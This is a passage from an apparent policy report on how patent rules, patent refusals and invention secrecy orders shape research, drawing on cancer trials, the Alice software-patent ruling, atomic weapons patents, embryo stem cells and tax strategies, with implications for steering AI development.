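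Some governments have looked for ways to pay antibiotic developers regardless of how much they sell. A British pilot scheme offers developers £10 million a year for ten years for priority antibiotics. An AI safety tool might need similar support if its benefits went mostly to people other than the buyer, because giving its developer a longer monopoly would not bring in more customers.

### A patent clock that starts before the trials

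*Valuing Medical Innovation* (Hemel and Ouellette, 2023) lists antibiotics among the areas where US law gives companies weak incentives to innovate. It also lists cancer prevention and early-stage cancer treatment, where time is a large part of the problem.

Drug companies almost always file their main patents before clinical trials, because a competitor might otherwise file first. The longer the trials take, the less of the patent term is left when the drug goes on sale. A cancer trial usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes many years if most of them would have survived for many years without the drug. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) argue in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* that companies therefore do too little research on early cancers and prevention.

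"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?" compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for a three-year trial of a drug for metastatic cancer, which had spread to other parts of the body. The publicly funded National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for localised cancer.

Budish and colleagues compare how long a company can profit from an invention with how long society benefits from it. Both periods begin when sales start, but the company's ends when the patent expires. If the invention never becomes obsolete, and companies and society discount the future at the same yearly rate *r*, the ratio between the two discounted periods is

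1 − (1 + r)^−(20 − L),

where *L* is the number of years between filing the patent and the first sale. At a rate of 8%, the company has a monopoly for 73% of the invention's discounted life if trials take three years, but only 14% if they take 18. At 20 years, nothing is left.

US law restores some of this time. A company can get an extra half-year of patent life for each year of trials, up to a total of five extra years, as long as no more than 14 years of patent life remain after approval. In the 18-year example, this raises the share from 14% to 42%, still far below 73%.

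A uniform patent term therefore steers research too, even though nobody designed it to favour drugs for late-stage cancer. It favours any invention that companies can bring to market quickly, so an AI safety method that needed 15 years of testing would be at a disadvantage.

### Evidence from cancer trials

Budish and colleagues matched a registry of US cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records. Trials were much more common for patients with a poor outlook:

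| Type of trial | Patients' five-year survival | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cancer | Generally very low | Over 17,000 |
| Metastatic cancer | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Regional cancer (spread nearby) | About 50% | Around 10,000 |
| Localised cancer | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | Around 500 |

Across 201 groups of patients, defined mostly by cancer type and stage, each 10-percentage-point increase in survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients made little difference. This correlation alone doesn't prove that patents play a role, because early-stage cancers might offer fewer scientific leads or attract less demand for drugs.

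Blood cancers provided a way to check this, because the FDA often accepts blood cell counts and bone marrow measurements as evidence that a drug for these cancers works. With such measures, called surrogate endpoints, companies need not wait to see how long patients live. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number did not fall as survival rose. Among patients with low survival, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers did not have more trials, which suggests that the difference isn't just due to blood cancers being easier to study.

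Society also has good reason to prefer research that brings benefits sooner, so some decline in long trials is desirable. To test whether companies avoid long trials too much, Budish and colleagues compared privately and publicly funded trials. Both became less common as survival time rose, but private trials declined significantly more steeply. This evidence is weaker because the registry did not record the sponsor for about half the trials. However, all six cancer-prevention treatments that the FDA had approved relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials, which supports the finding.

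Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost around 890,000 years of life because of long development times, a loss of $89 billion at $100,000 per year of life. The estimate compares actual research with what would have happened if companies could have finished their trials sooner, so it does not measure how many years of life a longer patent would save.

### How much of this is due to patents?

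Companies might neglect long projects even with perfect patent protection, because managers or investors are too impatient. Budish and colleagues call this short-termism and acknowledge that they cannot separate it from the effect of the patent term. If short-termism explains most of the underinvestment in long projects, changing the patent term will help much less than public funding or valid surrogate endpoints. Relying on surrogate endpoints is also risky, because a drug can improve a test result without helping patients live longer.

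Later work strengthens the case that patents affect research. In *Missing Markets for Innovation*, Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025) found that research into new uses for existing drugs nearly stopped once companies could no longer enforce their rights over those uses. Impatience alone would not explain such a drop. The finding does not show how much early-stage cancer research a longer patent would produce, especially because companies can sometimes extend their protection with additional patents. Durvasula and Ouellette report in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* that the number of patents per drug has risen sharply.

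*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials in poorer countries, disputes the claim that companies avoid patients with long survival times. It found that companies mostly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, several of which have high survival. This objection is not very convincing, because these cancers are also common and have large markets, and Budish and colleagues found fewer trials for patients with better survival even when they compared different stages of the same cancer.

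They suggest starting the protection period when a drug reaches the market. The FDA could do this through exclusivity, without a change to patent law. Biologic drugs already get 12 years of exclusivity from approval. Under the assumptions of their model, the best policy would go further and give longer protection to inventions that take longer to develop. But among preventive treatments, this would only help those that a company can sell. A long trial might show that an exercise routine prevents heart disease, but the company that paid for the trial could not charge people for exercising.

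## Software patents: what happened when courts withdrew them

Congress strengthened protection for orphan drugs and antibiotics. With software, US courts made programs and business methods easier to patent in the 1990s, but in 2014 the Supreme Court made many of them unpatentable again. If software companies depended on patents, their research and funding should have suffered after 2014. Researchers have looked for this effect in several ways, and most have not found it.

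### How courts opened patents to software

US courts were long suspicious of patents on algorithms because abstract ideas cannot be patented. In 1994 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, decided in *In re Alappat* that an inventor could patent a new algorithm by combining it with what Bessen (2015) calls "a trivial physical step". Companies then began patenting software on a large scale.

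The same court allowed patents on business methods in *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998). Signature had patented a computer system that let several mutual funds pool their investments and calculated each fund's share every day. The court found the system eligible because it produced "a useful, concrete and tangible result", in this case a share price. It also rejected the idea that business methods as a category could not be patented. Companies could now seek patents on computerised ways of selling, lending or trading.

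Meanwhile, copyright protection for software was shrinking. Lotus, the maker of the spreadsheet program 1-2-3, sued Borland for copying its menu of commands. Borland had written its own code but wanted to let Lotus users switch without learning new commands. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), an appeals court decided that the menu was a method of operation, which copyright does not cover. The Supreme Court split evenly, which left the ruling in place.

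In 2007 the economists Josh Lerner and Feng Zhu used this case to test whether companies replace one right with another. They found that companies affected by the ruling sped up their patenting more than others did. Losing copyright did little visible harm to these companies or to their incentive to innovate. Those that turned to patents even tended to increase their sales and research spending, although this may be because growing companies file more patents. A government that weakens one right to discourage a technology may therefore lead developers to rely on another.

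By the early 2000s, software's share of new US patents had risen to 15%. In *An Empirical Look at Software Patents*, Bessen and Hunt (2004) found that growth in research spending, the number of programmers and productivity could not explain the increase, and concluded that software patents had probably become more cost-effective to obtain. Software publishers held only 5% of them. Most belonged to large manufacturers in industries where companies collect patents for strategic reasons, such as bargaining with rivals. Bessen and Hunt also found that companies with more software patents spent less on research relative to their size, the opposite of what patents are supposed to achieve.

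This is only a correlation, and a company whose research is declining may patent more to profit from its old work. Critics also argued that the sample was unrepresentative. It included the companies responsible for most patents but covered the newest and smallest companies less well, and those might need patents most.

### What *Alice* decided

Alice Corporation, an Australian company, owned patents on a computerised way to settle trades. When two parties exchange money, one of them may pay and then discover that the other can't. Alice's solution was to put an intermediary between them. In simplified form, it claimed a method in which a computer:

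- keeps a "shadow" account for each party
- updates these accounts during the day and blocks any trade that a party cannot afford
- instructs the parties' real banks at the end of the day to carry out the permitted trades.

CLS Bank asked a court in 2007 to declare the patents invalid, and Alice countersued. When the case reached the full Federal Circuit, seven of the ten judges considered the method ineligible, but they gave different reasons. They split five to five on whether Alice could patent a computer system that carried out the method. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Alice on both and applied a test with two steps:

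1. Is the claim directed at something unpatentable, such as an abstract idea? Alice's claim was, because settling trades through an intermediary is an old business practice.
2. If so, does the rest of the claim turn the idea into a patentable application? Alice's claim did not, because it only required an ordinary computer to do ordinary things, such as keeping records and sending instructions.

If Alice had invented a new way of storing the accounts that made the computer itself work faster, its claim could well have passed. But the Court did not define "abstract" or explain how much an inventor has to add to an abstract idea, so companies often could not tell whether their patents were still valid.

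*Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2024) lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that filed briefs supporting CLS. Some of the largest software companies apparently thought they would do better with fewer software patents. Investors were not very alarmed by the ruling. In the days around it, shares in the 5% of companies with the most to lose fell by about 0.8% relative to the stock market.

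### How much patenting fell

In the three years after the *Alice* ruling, examiners cited it in rejecting more than 33,700 applications, about 80% of which companies had filed before the ruling. Federal courts also wholly or partly invalidated 781 existing patents on the same ground within five years of the ruling, more than eleven times as many as in the previous five, according to a count cited in *Patent Protection and Innovative Entrepreneurship* (Lamberova and Ananyev, 2024).

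The effect varied widely between types of software, as figures from the 2022 version of the study by Acikalin and colleagues show:

| Type of software | Share of 2013 applications rejected under *Alice* | Change in yearly applications, 2013 to 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 42.1% | −52.0% |
| Payment systems | 36.7% | +4.2% |
| Commerce | 36.2% | −34.7% |
| Video games | 27.4% | −18.4% |
| Computer security | 5.0% | +1.2% |
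| Network security | 4.3% | +39.5% |

Applications for payment systems rose slightly even though examiners had rejected more than a third of those from 2013. Attorneys may have learned to describe payment inventions in more technical terms, or the market may have grown so quickly that companies kept filing anyway. Security software, which matters most for AI misuse, was largely unaffected.

Acikalin and colleagues estimate that *Alice* led to at least 3,237 fewer patents a year across the 20 most affected areas of technology. They used a language model to score each patent's similarity to applications that examiners had rejected under *Alice*, and sorted the patents into ten groups by score. They then compared each group's share of all patents in 2017 with its average share in 2011–2013. The highest-scoring group's share fell by 62%, so if that group had contained 1,000 patents in 2013, the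 method would count 620 as lost. The losses for all groups with scores above 0.3 add up to 3,237, or about 10% of the patents granted in these areas in 2013.

The calculation assumes that without the ruling, companies would have kept patenting the same mix of inventions. It also counts only 2017 patents that companies applied for after the ruling. This leaves out applications that took longer to examine, so some of the missing patents may have been granted later. The total number of patents granted in the 20 areas rose from 31,249 in 2013 to 32,662 in 2017.

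Another estimate is a fall of about 75%, but only in technology areas that *Alice* affected directly. The two figures are probably compatible, since the 20 broader areas include a lot of software that remained patentable.

### Research spending at listed companies

Fewer patents need not mean less research. To find out what happened to research, Acikalin and colleagues measured how exposed each listed company was to the ruling:

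exposure = sum of (value of each patent × its probability of rejection) ÷ annual sales.

For example, suppose a company has annual sales of $100 million and two patents worth $10 million each. If the model gives one patent a 90% chance of rejection and the other 10%, the company's exposure is ($9 million + $1 million) ÷ $100 million, or 0.1. The model classified 80% of test cases correctly, but always predicting "not rejected" would have been right 67% of the time.

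They then used difference-in-differences to compare more and less exposed companies before (2011–2013) and after (2015–2017) the ruling. The data covered 1,020 affected companies and 2,382 of their competitors. "Small" companies were those with below-median assets for their industry, though even these were publicly traded.

Both large and small exposed companies patented less, but otherwise their experiences differed:

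- Research spending did not change significantly at large companies. At small ones, it rose by an estimated 93% relative to sales for each standard deviation of exposure.
- Small companies' operating margins fell by 31 percentage points, and their market value fell by 13% relative to the book value of their assets.
- Small companies' annual reports mentioned nondisclosure agreements 46% more often, a sign that they were relying more on secrecy.
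- Large companies' yearly sales growth rose by about 1.2 percentage points. They also faced fewer patent lawsuits and spent less on buying companies that held patents.

Small companies probably spent more on research because they had lost an advantage and needed new products to replace it. Venture capitalists were funding more startups with similar products, and rivals' products were becoming more like their own. Large companies could also copy their technology without buying them.

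The directions of these effects are more convincing than their sizes. The estimated rise in small companies' research was 77% in the 2022 version. In the 2024 version, it is 56% when patents are valued by how often later patents cite them. The ratio of research to sales can also rise because sales fall, and higher research spending by itself reduces operating margins.

The description of the data also contains an error. Acikalin and colleagues report a mean exposure of 0.062, a median of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.025, but a mean and a median can never be more than one standard deviation apart. The error matters because they express their results per standard deviation. However, they found no effects when they assigned exposure to companies at random, which makes it less likely that the basic pattern is an accident. Acikalin and Caskurlu write in *ACHP Data Library* that the version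 of the paper forthcoming in the Journal of Financial Economics uses a newer model to estimate the patents' exposure.

A separate study by Sridhar Srinivasan also found no fall in research. *More Evidence Is In—Alice Has Been Good For R&D* (Patent Progress, 2018) reports that research spending grew significantly at companies with a moderate share of business method patents, while those with the highest share spent almost as much as before. The article's author works for a computer industry association and was keen to defend *Alice*, but the proposed explanation is reasonable. Many companies hold patents to deter lawsuits by threatening a countersuit. When lawsuits over weak patents become less of a threat, these companies can move some of the money they spend on defensive patents into research. Consistent with this explanation, startups whose risk of being sued fell most after *Alice* became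 less likely to buy patents from others.

### Venture funding for startups

Listed companies can pay for research out of sales, but many startups need investors, who may want to see a patent first. Lamberova and Ananyev compared startups that had at least one software patent before 2014 with startups that had none, giving more weight to companies whose earlier funding had followed a similar path. After *Alice*, the startups with software patents raised about $2.6 million less per year, with a 95% range of $0.5 million to $4.7 million. The whole drop came from later funding rounds, perhaps because startups rarely have patents when they first raise money.

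But startups in software-heavy categories did not close more often. Fewer were acquired, and more went public. Lamberova and Ananyev think the ruling helped startups survive by protecting them from patent assertion entities, often called "patent trolls" by critics, which make no products and earn money by enforcing patents. One such firm, MPHJ, sent letters demanding payment to more than 16,000 companies in 2012 and 2013 without filing a lawsuit. After *Alice*, companies that received such a threat could more easily ask a court to declare the patent invalid, and the rate of these cases roughly doubled for software patents.

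In court rulings on eligibility from July 2014 to June 2019, however, individual inventors and the companies they had founded were more likely to lose their patents than patent trolls or any other group. Court records also leave out disputes that ended with a letter or never started, so they can't show how much trouble *Alice* saved startups.

Helmers and Love (2025), in *Patent Protection and Software Firm Financing*, reached a different conclusion about funding. Among startups with patents, they found that those more exposed to *Alice* did no worse than those less exposed in financing, growth or their chances of a successful sale or public offering. Leaving out startups without patents makes the comparison more like-for-like, since startups with and without software patents can differ in many other ways. But if investors became wary of all software patents, as Lamberova and Ananyev believe,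 both groups would have suffered and the comparison would not show it.

Both studies estimate how the ruling affected startups that held patents, so they can miss its effect on new startups and on those that never wanted a patent. A comparison between industries can include those effects. In one such comparison, venture funding rose by an estimated 42% in industries where startups had often sought the kinds of patents that *Alice* affected, relative to other industries. The increase was largest where patent assertion entities had been most active, and these entities bought fewer of the affected patents after the ruling.

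That pattern supports the idea that the old patents had been discouraging investment. But the most exposed industries included fast-growing ones such as online commerce and finance, where funding might have boomed anyway, so the 42% figure is stronger evidence against a large loss than for a large benefit.

### Why a patent can help one startup and hold back its industry

The best evidence that startups benefit from patents comes from differences between patent examiners. The US patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some are much more lenient than others, so similar startups can get different decisions by luck. *What is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2017) used these differences to estimate how patents affect startups. Its sample included over 45,000 companies, according to Written Description's *Do Patents Help Startups?* (2016).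 Startups that won a patent increased jobs and sales faster and found it easier to raise money. Delays in examination slowed startups' growth even if they eventually got the patent. Patents helped particularly with raising money in information technology and for inexperienced founders.

This is strong evidence, but it concerns one company's patent when its rivals can also get patents. Suppose ten similar startups compete for $100 million of venture money, and investors give an extra $5 million to each of the four that have a patent. Those four get $13 million each, and the other six get $8 million each. If a court invalidates all four patents, each startup may get $10 million. The four patent holders lose $3 million each, but total funding stays the same. If the patents had also exposed the other startups to lawsuits, investors might now put in more than $100 million.

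A ruling like *Alice* can reduce funding for patent holders, as Lamberova and Ananyev found, while funding for the industry grows. Acikalin and colleagues found a similar shift, with more venture money going to startups that competed with small companies exposed to *Alice*.

The benefit to individual companies may also depend on the kind of software. Hicks (2024), in *Do Patents Drive Investment in Software?*, studied startups with business method software and found no evidence that a patent helped them attract early venture funding or made a later sale or public offering more likely. In older data on venture-backed software companies, those with patents raised more money and lasted longer, but about three quarters of the companies had raised money without any patents.

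Investors disagree that patents matter so little. *Patent Eligibility and Investment* (Taylor 2021) surveyed 475 investors, who overwhelmingly said that patent eligibility was important to their decisions. But people answering a survey about patents may overstate how much a patent would have changed a particular decision. The survey also covered many industries, and investors in a biotechnology company have more reason to care about patents than investors in an app.

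Schultz (2025), in *Declining Patent Reliability and Venture Capital Reallocation*, reports that patent-intensive industries received over half of US venture capital in 2004 but only 28% in 2017. Several changes weakened patents during this period, including *Alice*. However, the share may have fallen because internet companies attracted huge investments in those years, and the decline began a decade before *Alice*. If weaker patents were responsible, the main harm seems to have been in medicine, where the share going to pharmaceutical startups fell from 7% to under 1%.

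*The Effect of Patent Litigation and Patent Assertion Entities on Entrepreneurial Activity* (Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker, 2015) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. It found that venture investment rises with the number of patents in litigation up to a point, then falls. The pattern was strongest for technology patents and negligible for pharmaceuticals. Some patent enforcement may reassure investors, while a lot of it makes a new company risky to invest in. By 2014, software may have passed the point where more patents helped.

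### Would refusing patents slow dangerous AI software?

The *Alice* evidence suggests that if a government refused to grant patents on software it wanted to discourage, such as programs that automate cyberattacks, the number of patents would fall much more than the amount of such software.

The earlier example helps explain why. With a patent, the invention earns $100 million a year for 20 years, worth $982 million today. Without one, secrecy and a head start still bring in $80 million a year, worth $785 million today. Refusing the patent therefore stops the project only if it costs between $785 million and $982 million. A cheaper project is profitable without a patent, and a more expensive one would lose money even with one.

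Refusing patents to everyone could even encourage the project. Suppose the developer had been spending $25 million a year on licences and lawsuits over other companies' patents. With patents, it keeps $75 million a year, worth $736 million in total. Without them, it keeps the full $80 million a year. Making the technology unpatentable would therefore make a $750 million project profitable.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the kinds of effects *Alice* had. Research spending at exposed companies did not fall, and more startups entered their markets. More entrants would be undesirable if the technology were dangerous. More secrecy could also make it harder for outsiders to see what companies are building.

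These studies mostly measure how much companies spend or raise in total, but a policy of differential technological development needs to change which projects companies choose. A company could have stopped developing unpatentable financial software, moved its engineers to something else and reported the same research budget. Patent Progress suggests that the companies with the most business method patents did this. If so, refusing patents might steer some developers away from dangerous software even if their total spending stays the same. Testing this would require data that do not depend on patents, covering either individual projects or the products in each category.

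*Alice* was also a fairly mild change. The rule was vague, applicants could often rewrite their claims, and the patent office scaled back its effect with new guidelines in 2019. A clear and permanent refusal to grant patents in one narrow category might have a larger effect on a small company with only one product, especially if it hoped to raise late-stage funding or sell itself to a larger company.

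Advanced AI models also cost far more to develop than most of the software in these studies, so their developers have more to lose from imitation. But a company can keep a model on its own servers and sell access to it, which protects much of its income without a patent.

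## Nuclear weapons, human embryos and tax schemes: refusing patents and ordering secrecy

In *Alice*, the Supreme Court cut back software patents because of a general rule about abstract ideas, and wasn't trying to discourage software. But governments have refused some patents because they objected to the inventions or to somebody owning them, or feared what people would learn from the applications. The United States has refused patents on atomic weapons since 1946 and on tax strategies since 2011, and the European Union refuses them for certain uses of human embryos. The US government can also order inventors to keep their patent applications secret, as it did more than 11,000 times during the Second World War.

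### Atomic weapons

Physicists tried to use patents to control nuclear technology before anyone had built any. Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. In an interview for MIRI, an AI safety research institute, the historian Alex Wellerstein said that physicists of Szilard's generation had begun to see patents as a way to assert control over their work.

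The US government went much further during the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb. *Patenting the bomb*, Wellerstein's history of the episode, describes a secret attempt to monopolise patent rights for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Everyone working on the project had to assign their inventions in the field to their government. An enemy would hardly have respected an American patent, and Picker (2014), following Wellerstein, thinks the purpose was to control the field after the war. A radio report carried by WVIA (2008) adds the worries that scientists who owned patents might use them to influence what the government did with the bomb, and that an outsider might patent something first.

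The government filed its applications under a procedure that kept them secret. After the war, Captain Robert Lavender, the project's patent adviser, assured senators that the applications were in "separate safes" at the patent office. When the committee's chairman asked why anyone needed to patent the bomb itself, Lavender replied that many people would file applications once it had gone off, and the government wanted to file first.

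Congress replaced this arrangement with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Newman and Miller, in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, explain how it treated different inventions:

| Invention | Patent rights under the 1946 Act |
|---|---|
| Useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, such as plutonium | None; Congress revoked existing patents |
| Also useful for other purposes, such as a vacuum pump | Ordinary rights, except over weapons and the production of fissionable material |
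| Used in nuclear research, such as a cyclotron | Ordinary rights, except that researchers could build their own copy |

Owners of revoked patents were entitled to "just compensation", based mainly on the royalties they could otherwise have earned. People whose new inventions could not be patented could ask for an award that reflected how novel, useful and important the invention was. Before the Act, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had patented a process for slowing down neutrons that was basic to producing atomic energy. Their dispute with the government over royalties, described in *Slow Neutrons*, ended in 1953 with a payment of $300,000.

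The ban on patents made little practical difference to inventors, because the Act also gave the government a monopoly over fissionable material and atomic weapons. Someone who invented a better way to make plutonium could not build the equipment without a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, and had no customer other than the Commission. Newman and Miller concluded that refusing a patent took away "nothing of practical value". Newman was not a neutral observer, having been counsel to the Senate committee on atomic energy, but the argument is sound, because a right to exclude competitors is worth nothing in a market that the government has closed to everyone.

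Refusing patents was more important for secrecy, because an ordinary patent on plutonium production would have published the method. Some opponents of the Act suggested permanently secret patents instead, but Congress never seriously considered this. Newman and Miller thought the idea absurd, since a court could not sensibly try a lawsuit over a patent that nobody was allowed to read.

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and narrowed the ban on patents. The ban in U.S. Congress' *Patents and Inventions* (1946) covered both weapons and the production of fissionable material. The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, bars patents only on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. Anyone who invents something useful for producing or using nuclear material must still report it to the government within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application.

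The ban did not stop weapons research, and Congress never intended it to. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and by then the Soviet Union and Britain had atomic bombs. The people who built these weapons worked for governments and did not need patents to make a profit. The history is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government refused patents on a dangerous technology but let private companies sell it.

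### How secrecy orders work

Congress first allowed the patent office to keep inventions secret during the First World War, and did so again in 1940. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power permanent. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes the procedure:

1. Staff at the patent office compare new applications with a list of sensitive technologies and send possible matches to a defence agency or another relevant agency.
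2. If the agency decides that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office issues a secrecy order.
3. The inventor may not tell anyone about the invention, and the office will not grant the patent while the order is in force.
4. In peacetime the order lasts one year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

An inventor who breaks a secrecy order can face a fine or prison and lose the patent. Inventors can appeal, but they may not know why the government chose their application. They can also claim compensation, although a congressional report in 1980 called that right "more illusory than real". Even the list of sensitive technologies is secret. The 1971 version, made public through a freedom of information request, included chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

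Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show a sharp rise in new orders:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

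*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since its listed date, gives a total of 6,543 secrecy orders in effect for 2025. That is 72 more than the official total for 2024, which matches the page's count of 102 new orders and 30 lifted.

The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. The orders vary in strictness. 145 were of the type for export-controlled technology, which mainly aims to keep information from going abroad, while another 94 covered classified inventions. Most orders apply to inventions by the government or its contractors, who already know that their work is sensitive.

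According to Calvin and Leung, one of governments' main aims in this area is to keep security-relevant AI inventions restricted or secret. But a secrecy order can only cover an invention that someone tries to patent. The patent office never reviews a training method that a company keeps as a trade secret, and an order comes too late if a researcher has already published the method. Nestor argues that early publication has become a bigger problem since 2013, when wider exceptions took effect that let inventors patent an invention after disclosing it. She proposes narrowing those exceptions for sensitive inventions and telling inventors more clearly which inventions are at risk.

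### What wartime secrecy did to research

Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office issued about one secrecy order for every 5,000 applications. During the Second World War it issued one for roughly every 25, covering radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. It lifted almost all of the wartime orders on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to study how secrecy affected later invention.

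He could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. The average secret patent later received over 1.5 times as many citations as other patents of the same type and year. Instead he compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. An application from 1940 could have been secret for five years, while one from 1945 was secret for a few months at most. If secret patents from 1945 did better than ordinary patents from the same year, but those from 1940 did not, longer secrecy is the likely reason.

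Gross identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 applications that the government had ordered secret. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945. As a further check, he used about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not order secret. He measured follow-on invention by citations in later patents. Patent examiners added most citations at that time, so a citation shows that two inventions are closely related, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

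Among companies and inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after adjusting for the differences among ordinary patents. They also received about 1.65 times as many citations. Gross found no effect for the office's contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

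Gross did not find that companies cited their own early secret patents less than their later ones. This suggests that the later patents didn't look better just because officials had become choosier as the war went on. A company always knew about its own inventions, so secrecy would only have held back others. The gap was largest among patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded. Secrecy seems to have suppressed follow-on work for a few years without making people forget the inventions for good.

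Companies were also more likely to stop patenting in a technology if the government had ordered a larger share of their applications in it kept secret, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without research contracts reacted most. Gross cannot rule out that companies kept inventing and switched to trade secrets, but he thinks they more likely changed what they researched, because large companies, which would find it easier to rely on secrecy, reacted less.

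He also found signs of delayed sales. He searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from the other patents. This evidence covers only one company, and its competitors might have sold similar products in the meantime.

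Secrecy mostly seems to have worked. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became much more common in books from 1945 onward. There was no similar increase for words from patents that officials had considered making secret but didn't. But ordinary military classification was also in force, so the effect may not be due to secrecy orders alone.

Wartime secrecy therefore pushed companies out of particular technologies, which *Alice* did not clearly do. This is probably because secrecy orders, besides withholding a patent, stopped companies from publishing an invention and often from selling it. The orders also covered defensive technologies such as radar, because officials asked whether an invention would help the enemy, not whether it was protective. If a government applied the same test to AI, it might well order secrecy for a new method of protecting computer networks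 and slow down everyone who could have improved it.

### Stem cells from human embryos

The German neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle held a patent on nerve cell precursors made from human embryonic stem cells, which doctors hoped to use against diseases such as Parkinson's. Researchers usually obtained these stem cells by destroying embryos a few days old. Greenpeace challenged the patent. A 1998 EU directive bars patents on uses of human embryos "for industrial or commercial purposes", and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret this ban.

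In *Brüstle v. Greenpeace* (2011), the Court interpreted the exclusion broadly and counted every fertilised human egg as an embryo. An invention was unpatentable if making it required destroying an embryo, even if this had happened long before and the application did not mention it. The Court also rejected an exception for scientific research, because a patent by its nature concerns commercial use.

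Courts soon narrowed the exclusion. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a version of Brüstle's patent that left out cells obtained by destroying embryos. Two years later the EU court decided that an unfertilised egg stimulated to divide is not an embryo if it cannot develop into a human being. Companies could then patent stem cell inventions in Europe if they could obtain the cells from such eggs or by another method that did not destroy embryos.

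The ruling left the research legal wherever national law allowed it, as in Britain and Sweden, and companies could still seek patents in the United States. Work on treatments continued, and in 2023 doctors in Lund, Sweden, transplanted nerve cells made from embryonic stem cells into a patient with Parkinson's. One trial does not show how many other projects companies abandoned. A move away from embryos after 2011 would also be hard to interpret, because it could be due to the ruling, to funding rules or to scientists' discovery by 2007 of how to turn adult human cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones.

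The exclusion gave companies a reason to prefer methods that spare embryos, because they could patent those. Where a safer substitute exists, refusing patents on only the objectionable method might therefore have more effect than refusing them on the whole technology. It is unclear how much this incentive affected stem cell research, and the timing of the 2007 discovery suggests that scientists were already looking for alternatives.

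### Tax strategies

After *State Street* opened business methods to patents in 1998, advisers began to patent ways of reducing tax. One patent covered a method of putting stock options into a trust so that their owner could pass on wealth with less tax. In 2006 Wealth Transfer Group, which owned the patent, sued John Rowe, a former chairman of the insurer Aetna, for using the method without permission. They settled the following year.

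Accountants objected that people might have to pay royalties for a legal way of arranging their taxes. Some critics also worried that taxpayers would take a patent as a sign that the government approved of the scheme. In the America Invents Act of 2011, Congress stopped the patent office from granting patents on tax strategies. It did this by telling examiners to treat any strategy for reducing, avoiding or deferring tax as if it were already known, rather than by declaring tax strategies ineligible. A new strategy can therefore never make an invention new or non-obvious. The rule does not cover software used solely for preparing tax returns, and patents granted before the Act stayed in force.

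The rule was mainly about ownership, and it could have increased tax avoidance, because any adviser can copy an unpatented scheme. The rule also removes a reward for inventing new schemes, but advisers had been inventing them long before 1998 and could still charge clients for advice. A government that wants less tax avoidance can change the tax law.

The 2011 rule's effect would be hard to find in figures on tax avoidance. Congress had introduced tougher penalties in 2010 for transactions with no purpose except saving tax. In 2014, *Alice* threatened most of the same patents, so the rule had less than three years in which it could have made much difference on its own.

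### What the TRIPS treaty allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit members' freedom to refuse patents. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), in force since 1995, requires members to offer patents "in all fields of technology" for inventions that are new, inventive and useful in industry. Article 27.1 also forbids discrimination between fields.

Patent rules can still differ between fields. In a dispute over Canadian drug patents in 2000, a WTO panel said governments may have genuine reasons to deal with problems that arise only in certain product areas. The treaty also does not define "invention", which leaves room for general exclusions such as the American rule on abstract ideas.

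Article 27.2 allows a country to refuse a patent when preventing commercial exploitation of the invention within its territory is necessary to protect public order (*ordre public*) or morality, including to protect human life and health. The country may not refuse merely because its own law prohibits the exploitation. The European exclusion for embryos relies on this kind of moral ground.

Article 73 contains the security exception. It allows a country to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, which gives secrecy orders a fairly clear basis. A country may also take other measures that it considers necessary for its security, but only if they concern:

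- fissionable materials
- trade in arms, or in other goods supplied to the military
- war or another "emergency in international relations".

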